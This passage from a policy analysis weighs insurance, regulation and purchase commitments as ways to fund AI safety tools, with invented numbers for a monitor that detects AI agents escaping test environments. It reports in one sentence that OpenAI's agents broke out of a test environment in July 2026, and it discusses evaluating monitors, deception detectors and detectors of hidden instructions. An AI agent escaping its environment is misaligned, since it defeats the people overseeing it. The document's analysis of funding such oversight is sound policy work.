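Insurers first sold cyber policies in the late 1990s, and by the late 2010s they were a major line of business. CSIS argues that the market matured without developing a way to verify customers' security. It cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), insurers asked increasingly detailed questions but struggled to learn which protections reduced risk the most.

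Insurers had more success with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and they eventually agreed to make it a minimum requirement. Trout and colleagues think that an earlier agreement could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a company has turned on multi-factor authentication, but it is much harder to check how many attacks an AI filter misses.

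After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists pooled claims records to work out which practices prevented deaths. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts consider the project a major cause. AI insurers will have less time to learn from claims, because a company may replace its AI agents several times before an insurer has enough data on the first ones.

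### When insurance makes an industry safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions that make this likely.

Insurers can improve safety only where the market neglects a risk, so they can do more about rare disasters that mainly hurt third parties than about everyday mistakes that customers already punish. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance for severe accidents, such as storage tank leaks, seems to have made them more careful.

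The insurer must also have enough at stake. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do best. An insurer with few competitors can invest more in prevention because rivals cannot easily take the benefit.

Demand also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered a whole industry under a negligence rule would want every company to meet the usual standard, but it might resist research that raised the standard, because its customers would then lose more lawsuits.

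### A compulsory pool that pays for research

Trout proposes that governments make the leading AI developers insure themselves against named catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or an attack on critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because a captive would do little to challenge its parent's decisions.

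Ordinary insurers would probably not offer that much cover. The developers could then form a mutual, and if they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool. Either way, one organisation would probably insure the whole frontier industry.

Such an organisation would have a reason to fund shared research. Suppose it covers five developers, each with expected claims of $100 million a year, and a $40 million project on detecting dangerous behaviour would cut those claims by 10% for a year. A single developer would save only $10 million, so it would not pay for the project alone, but the organisation would save $50 million and so would fund it. It would not need to keep the findings secret, since all the developers that could use them would already be paying for the work.

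Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the policy's limit each year. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, or up to $1 billion a year for five developers. The pool would have to keep most of that to pay claims, but a twentieth of $1 billion would still provide $50 million a year for research, more than the £27 million fund that the UK's AI Security Institute has assembled.

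Trout concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to their customers' current products. They would be more likely to fund tests for dangerous abilities, or methods for controlling AI agents that might be untrustworthy.

The main precedent is encouraging, but American nuclear operators formed their mutual insurer only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurer requires members to join an industry body that inspects their plants, and its premiums reflect the results. But the operators already had liability insurance before the accident, so cover alone was not enough to prevent it. AI developers also compete more fiercely than power companies, and the owners of a mutual might be lenient with each other. Trout hopes that requiring a high financial rating would discourage the owners from setting premiums too low.

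### Harms larger than a company can pay for

A company can lose no more than it owns, which limits what liability can achieve. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $20 million. It would therefore refuse to pay $100 million a year to remove the danger, even though this would save society ten times that amount.

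Compulsory insurance helps only a little. Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover. If the developer bought that much at a price that reflected the risk, its yearly cost would rise from $20 million to $40 million, which is 4% of the expected harm. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025.

Insurers also fear that a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. They could then no longer rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. Leung and colleagues found no public product designed to cover such losses across many insurers.

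Governments have dealt with similar risks by sharing the largest losses. Under a 1957 US law, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, the whole industry pays for losses above that, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS suggests a similar arrangement for AI. This would help compensate victims, but developers would have no financial reason to prevent the harm covered by taxpayers unless they were charged for that coverage.

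### What the EU AI Act leads companies to buy

A law can also require companies to manage a risk before anyone is harmed. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but developers can do much of this work themselves.

Outside firms' sales come mainly from the voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluations, but contracts are confidential, so it is hard to tell how many extra tests the code has produced. METR has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, but the office oversees the rules, so the buyer is the regulator rather than a developer.

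The Act has also given insurers a new risk to cover. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered cover for violations of the Act to companies that develop or run their own generative AI models. This protects the buyer financially, but it makes the public safer only if AXA XL requires its customers to adopt better safeguards.

Vendors also face the risk that lawmakers will change their minds. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A startup that had developed a test for hiring software could find that its customers didn't need one for another 16 months.

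### Buying the minimum

A company that buys a tool only to satisfy a law has little reason to pay for a good one. American anti-discrimination law, for example, created a market largely for legal protection. Employers bought insurance against discrimination claims, along with advice from their insurers. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than creating a healthy workplace.

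CSIS fears a similar result in Illinois and New York, which now require frontier developers to get outside audits. Neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, so a developer could meet the requirement by choosing a lenient one.

From July 2027, Connecticut can license up to five organisations to check whether AI systems achieve outcomes that the state sets. Verification is voluntary, but courts will give it some weight if someone later sues. The nonprofit Fathom developed this approach. CSIS recommends it, but Fathom sponsored CSIS's research. Licensing should make the worst audits rarer, but a company that has earned its legal protection still gains little from exceeding the standard.

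### Comparison with purchase commitments

| | Who pays | When vendors gain customers | Does it reward more than the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies that cause harm, and their customers through higher prices | When companies expect to lose in court | Yes under strict liability, up to the company's assets |
| Insurance | Policyholders | When insurers add conditions or discounts | Only if the insurer can measure quality |
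| Legal duty | Companies that the law covers | Near the deadline, which lawmakers can postpone | Rarely |
| Purchase commitment | Donors, taxpayers or volunteer companies | When a product meets the agreed standard | Only if better products earn more |

Liability and legal duties are fairer because the companies that create the risk pay to reduce it. They can also outlast a donor's budget, but they work best for tools that already exist. A court is unlikely to blame a company for failing to use a detector that nobody has invented, and a law requiring one may only lead to delay, as the American biofuel targets did. A purchase commitment can specify a result that no current product achieves and offer enough money to make the attempt worthwhile.

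A commitment does not automatically reward quality. The pneumococcal scheme paid the same top-up for every vaccine that met its standard, but the British antibiotic scheme pays more for drugs that score higher.

Car insurers also reward better products by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash-test ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score well, and the institute then makes its tests harder. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in models from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s. Trout and colleagues attribute much of that drop to design changes the ratings encouraged.

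AI insurers could jointly fund a similar public test of how many attacks each filter misses. But an insurer that excludes AI losses would gain nothing from the results.

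## Designing a purchase commitment for AI safety tools

Nobody appears to have funded an advance market commitment for AI safety tools. The idea dates back to at least June 2024, when a reader of Pinsent's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (2024) replied that a group was thinking about one for AI safety credits. Since then, several organisations have published related proposals, and the British government has made purchase commitments for other kinds of AI product.

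### What the proposals would pay for

The proposal closest to the pneumococcal vaccine scheme was circulated in 2026 among effective altruists, a community that includes many AI safety donors. Donors would specify a tool and add to the price that AI labs pay for it, until a fixed sum ran out. The suggested products include software for interpreting what happens inside a model, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. The proposal omits the hardest part of designing such a commitment, which is specifying what each product would have to do.

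A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress recommends prizes for verification technology, which would let companies or governments check how others use AI chips without seeing private data. For example, a meter in a data centre could record how much power the chips draw, and software could use the readings to infer what type of work they are doing. The report suggests early prizes for this kind of inference and for faster cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed.

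The Institute for Progress also proposes a larger contest in which each team gets a small computing cluster and a development budget. Teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could then win prizes for secretly breaking an agreement or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the technology against people with a strong reason to defeat it. However, neither kind of prize would provide customers afterwards.

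In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes matching the type of funding to the maturity of the technology. Basic research would get fast grants. Advance market commitments would fund technologies for which engineers can define clear milestones, such as secure clusters for training large models. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service, but they will probably spend too little on defending against foreign governments, or on dangers that arise when many agents interact and it is unclear who is liable.

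Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, favours rewarding voluntary safety work. One proposed reward is a tax credit of perhaps 10% for anyone who buys AI services with a safety certificate. The credit would work much like a top-up and would also reward foreign developers that sell in the United States, but its cost would grow with sales unless Congress capped it. Arbel also proposes a tax credit for safety research, which would be push funding.

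Prizes have some support in Congress. A bill from December 2025 would authorise $10 million for competitions on making AI systems easier to understand and harder to attack, according to congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025). *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Booker's office, describes a bill that would offer prizes of at least $1 million and require the National Science Foundation to write the targets and tests.

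### Commitments that already have money

The clearest funded example of a purchase commitment in AI is for chips. In a 2025 letter, Britain's AI minister offered up to £100 million for chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). The *UK AI Hardware Plan* raised this to £150 million in 2026 and added a £250 million procurement. On December 6, 2026, ministers announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*).

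The UK government calls this an advance market commitment, but it chose the suppliers, so the arrangement is closer to Project BioShield's guaranteed procurement. The government expects a sale to a public supercomputer to help these chip companies win much larger orders from private data centres. Many safety tools mostly protect people other than the buyer, so their makers can't expect similar orders to follow.

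The promise's effect is hard to judge. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November, a month before its contract, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Private investors might have backed the company without the commitment, but they had known about it for a year. The government also owns shares in two of its suppliers, Fractile and OLIX, through its venture fund, which gives it a reason to be lenient if their chips fall short.

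The closest thing to a purchase commitment for AI safety tools is a competition on "agent security and resilience testing", run with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government launched it on August 31, 2026, as one of four competitions in its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), most contracts will be worth £1 million to £3 million, and startups may receive money upfront. The contracts pay for development and trials rather than a set quantity of a finished tool, so they are mostly push funding.

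The scheme has since grown to £180 million. Its first two contracts, together worth £5.1 million, went to military AI software and cheaper computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

Governments can also buy safety tools through ordinary contracts. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's register of contracts, lists a four-month, £440,000 contract with Grey Swan to test how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards on AI agents. A government that knows what it wants and who can build it doesn't need to offer a purchase commitment to the whole market.

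### The terms of a contract

Suppose donors want a monitor that notices when an AI agent starts to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Much of the damage from an escape would fall on outsiders, so labs would not pay the monitor's full value. The donors might offer these invented terms:

| Term | Offer |
|---|---|
| What the fund supports | One-year licences for an escape monitor |
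| Test | The monitor must catch 90% of staged escapes and raise few false alarms |
| Judge | An independent laboratory, which the fund pays the same whether the monitor passes or fails |
| Price | The customer pays $50,000 a licence and the fund adds $50,000 |
| Quantity | The first 1,000 licences, with about 250 expected each year |
| Total cap | $50 million |
| End date | The monitor must pass within two years, and the fund closes four years later |
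| Ownership | The supplier keeps the monitor but must sell it to any lab at the same price |

The donors should publish the standard but keep the staged escapes secret, so that suppliers know what to aim for but cannot train a monitor on the answers. Schmidt Sciences plans a similar competition for tools that detect deception by language models, in which teams will have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. The judge has to settle the test before companies invest. VaxGen, by contrast, signed its anthrax vaccine contract without knowing what evidence regulators would want.

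The Institute for Progress suggests that its prizes could be judged by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, or by experts it appoints. AI companies could help pay for judging. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that they pool their money, so that no company pays its own assessor. But these companies would also be the monitor's customers, and some might prefer an easy standard that lets them advertise a certified monitor cheaply.

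Proposals differ most on ownership. The British procurement scheme lets companies keep what they invent. Kraprayoon would let companies exploit the results commercially while giving the government unlimited rights for its own purposes. Arbel suggests compulsory licences at modest, fair rates. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required its finalists to release their systems as open source.

Releasing a tool for free protects the most people, but a top-up scheme wouldn't work for it because nobody buys a licence for a free tool. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that competition from imitators eliminates the returns on anything easy to copy. If donors want a method that everyone can use, they should pay a lump-sum prize for it instead.

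### What the supplier can expect to earn

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a startup would have to spend $30 million to develop the escape monitor, which would have a 40% chance of passing the test. Each licence costs $10,000 to supply. If the monitor passes, companies buy 1,000 licences and outsiders avoid $250 million of harm.

| | Without the fund | With the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs, if the monitor passes | $40m | $90m |
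| Expected revenue (40% chance) | $16m | $36m |
| Development cost | $30m | $30m |
| Expected profit | −$14m | +$6m |
| Expected payment by donors | $0 | $20m |
| Expected benefit to outsiders | $0 | $100m |

The fund turns the startup's expected loss of 47% into an expected gain of 20%, and outsiders gain $5 for each dollar the donors expect to pay. A 20% gain may still be too little for the startup. If revenue arrives about three years after the spending and investors want 15% a year, the fund would have to be about $74 million.

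The size of the fund also determines how many companies try to build a monitor. Ignoring the delay again, suppose a second startup has the same costs and an independent 40% chance of passing, and that the two would share the sales and the fund equally if both did. If both entered, each would expect to lose $1.2 million, so one would stay out. Raising the fund from $50 million to $54 million would make it just worthwhile for both to enter, which would raise the chance of getting at least one working monitor from 40% to 64%.

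### If the standard is easy to game

Now suppose the staged escapes leak. For $5 million, the startup could build a monitor that recognises those escapes and misses most others. It would have a 90% chance of passing, and customers could not tell it from a monitor that works. The startup would expect a profit of $76 million from the fake, against $6 million from an honest attempt. The donors would expect to pay $45 million and protect hardly anyone.

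Making customers pay part of the price gives little protection here. The startup could secretly refund the customer's $50,000 and still keep $40,000 of the top-up on every licence. The customer might agree to this just to get a certified monitor for free.

A better test would help more. Building an honest monitor is more profitable than building a fake only if the test passes fewer than about 12% of fakes. But the test must also reliably pass good monitors. If it rejected one in five of them, the honest startup's chance of success would fall to 32%, leaving it with an expected loss of $1.2 million.

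Arbel thinks gaming is a smaller problem than it looks. Big labs already spend heavily on making their models more capable, so they would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to that work and could damage their reputations. This is plausible for a big lab, but much less reassuring for a startup that would get half its income from the fund.

### If someone would have built the tool anyway

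Even an honest and effective monitor may be a poor use of donors' money. If the startup expected to sell 2,000 licences without help, it would expect a $2 million profit and go ahead anyway. The donors would still pay $50 million if the monitor worked.

Donors can rarely be sure whether a tool would have been built without their fund. If they think there is an 80% chance that someone would have built an equally good monitor anyway, they can credit the fund with only a fifth of the $100 million benefit, or $20 million, which just equals its expected cost. They could reduce the risk of funding a tool that would have existed anyway by choosing tools that investors have already turned down for lack of customers. They could also require a lower price for customers, so that more labs would install the monitor even if it would have been built without the fund.

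### The difficulty of specifying safety

The escape monitor has a fairly clear purpose, but "safety" in general does not, and a fund for it could pay for something else. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise with model capability, so a developer could earn a safety reward simply by releasing a more capable model.

The American prize bill has the same problem. The text published by Congress defines interpretability as the degree to which people can accurately understand how a model makes decisions and how its behaviour changes with its inputs. This describes the goal reasonably well, but a judge could not use it to decide who had won.

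*Pulling on AI safety with money* argues for pull funding but warns that entrants will be "laser focused on whatever we specify", which may not be safety. Donors can respond by buying narrower results, such as detecting a stated share of secret attacks, but several such purchases would still leave risks that none of them covers.

Grants can be gamed too. *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* argues that when donors rely on reputation and reports, researchers have a strong incentive to "safety-wash" their work. A flawed test at least gives outsiders something specific to criticise. But a persuasive grant application usually wins only one grant, while a flaw in a large purchase commitment could drain the whole fund.

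### Keeping a contract up to date

AI may also change faster than a contract can, and a monitor that catches today's agents might be useless against later ones. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, but only elevenfold in two.

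Shorter contracts and a standard that specified a result rather than a technique would help. The judge could stage new escapes every year with the latest models and end the top-ups for a monitor that failed. If the monitor had an 80% chance of passing each yearly retest, and customers kept buying it at the ordinary price after a failure, the startup's expected profit would fall from $6 million to about $0.8 million. Donors who want the right to update the test will therefore have to offer more money.

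The contract should also specify who may change the test and by how much. Otherwise, the donors could raise the standard after the startup had spent its $30 million, which would be another form of hold-up.

### Tools that labs build for themselves

A large lab may prefer to build its own monitor, because it knows its systems better than any supplier does and may not want another company's software on its research computers. If labs that would have bought 400 licences built their own, the startup could sell only 600, and it needs to sell about 833 to break even. The fund tops up a low price but does not make up for lost sales, so the startup would still expect to lose $8.4 million.

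The donors could also guarantee a minimum number of sales, but they should first ask the labs whether they would install any outside monitor. The donors could let labs compete for the fund too, provided that the winner sold its monitor to rivals and that no lab collected a top-up for using its own.

In-house work is not always a reliable substitute. Arbel reports that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%. A lab's own monitor also gives outsiders no independent evidence that the lab is watching its agents. But if a lab builds a good monitor and lets others inspect it, donors can spend their money elsewhere.

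### When grants work better

Most outside money for AI safety research is still awarded as grants, including the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million fund. The industry's own AI Safety Fund is spending its remaining money on narrow research projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work well when funders cannot predict who will succeed but can easily verify a solution. Much safety research meets only the first condition. Prizes also have limits for verification technology, which barely 50 people in the world work on, by the Institute for Progress' count. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a team without hardware could not compete for a prize that paid only at the end. The report therefore also recommends grants and shared test equipment.

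Funders can combine a grant with a demanding test. According to its *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA, a British research funding agency, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would use AI and mathematical proofs to secure critical systems, and another £2 million to £3 million for a team of attackers. The teams get paid even if their defences fail, but everyone learns how well the defences work. A funder could use those results to write the standard for a later purchase commitment.

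### Which tools a contract could specify today

The table answers the same question for tools across AI safety and defence. Each answer is an estimate of whether a judge could tell a good product from a bad one, not whether the product is worth buying.

| Tool | Could a contract specify it today? | What the judge could measure, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of hidden instructions | Yes | The share of new, secret attacks it catches, and its false alarms |
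| Proof that a software library is free of a stated flaw | Yes | A computer can check the proof |
| Tool that finds and repairs software flaws | Yes | How many planted flaws it repairs without breaking the program |
| Outbreak monitoring | Yes | The number of people covered, accuracy and speed of reporting |
| Meter that identifies what AI chips are doing | Yes, for known types of work | Accuracy, including when an operator tries to disguise the work |
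| Detector of faked voices or video | Partly | The judge needs a constant supply of new kinds of fake |
| Escape monitor or emergency shutdown for AI agents | Partly | Future agents may behave differently from those in a drill |
| Secure cluster for training AI models | Partly | Hired attackers may be weaker than a foreign government |
| Outside audit of a developer | Partly | A judge can check the auditor's access and methods, but not easily what the auditor missed |
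| Detector of deception by AI models | Only for deception that researchers have planted | Nobody can list every case of real deception to check it against |
| Method for making a much more capable model safe | No | There is no agreed test, and the model does not exist yet |

A tool that is easy to specify may still not justify a purchase commitment. Companies already buy tools that detect hidden instructions, and banks buy tools that detect faked voices, so a fund for either would risk paying for tools that firms would build anyway. Chip meters are a better candidate because they have hardly any customers today. A fund could pay for meters that correctly identified disguised work in a real data centre, but the data centre's owner would have to agree to install them.
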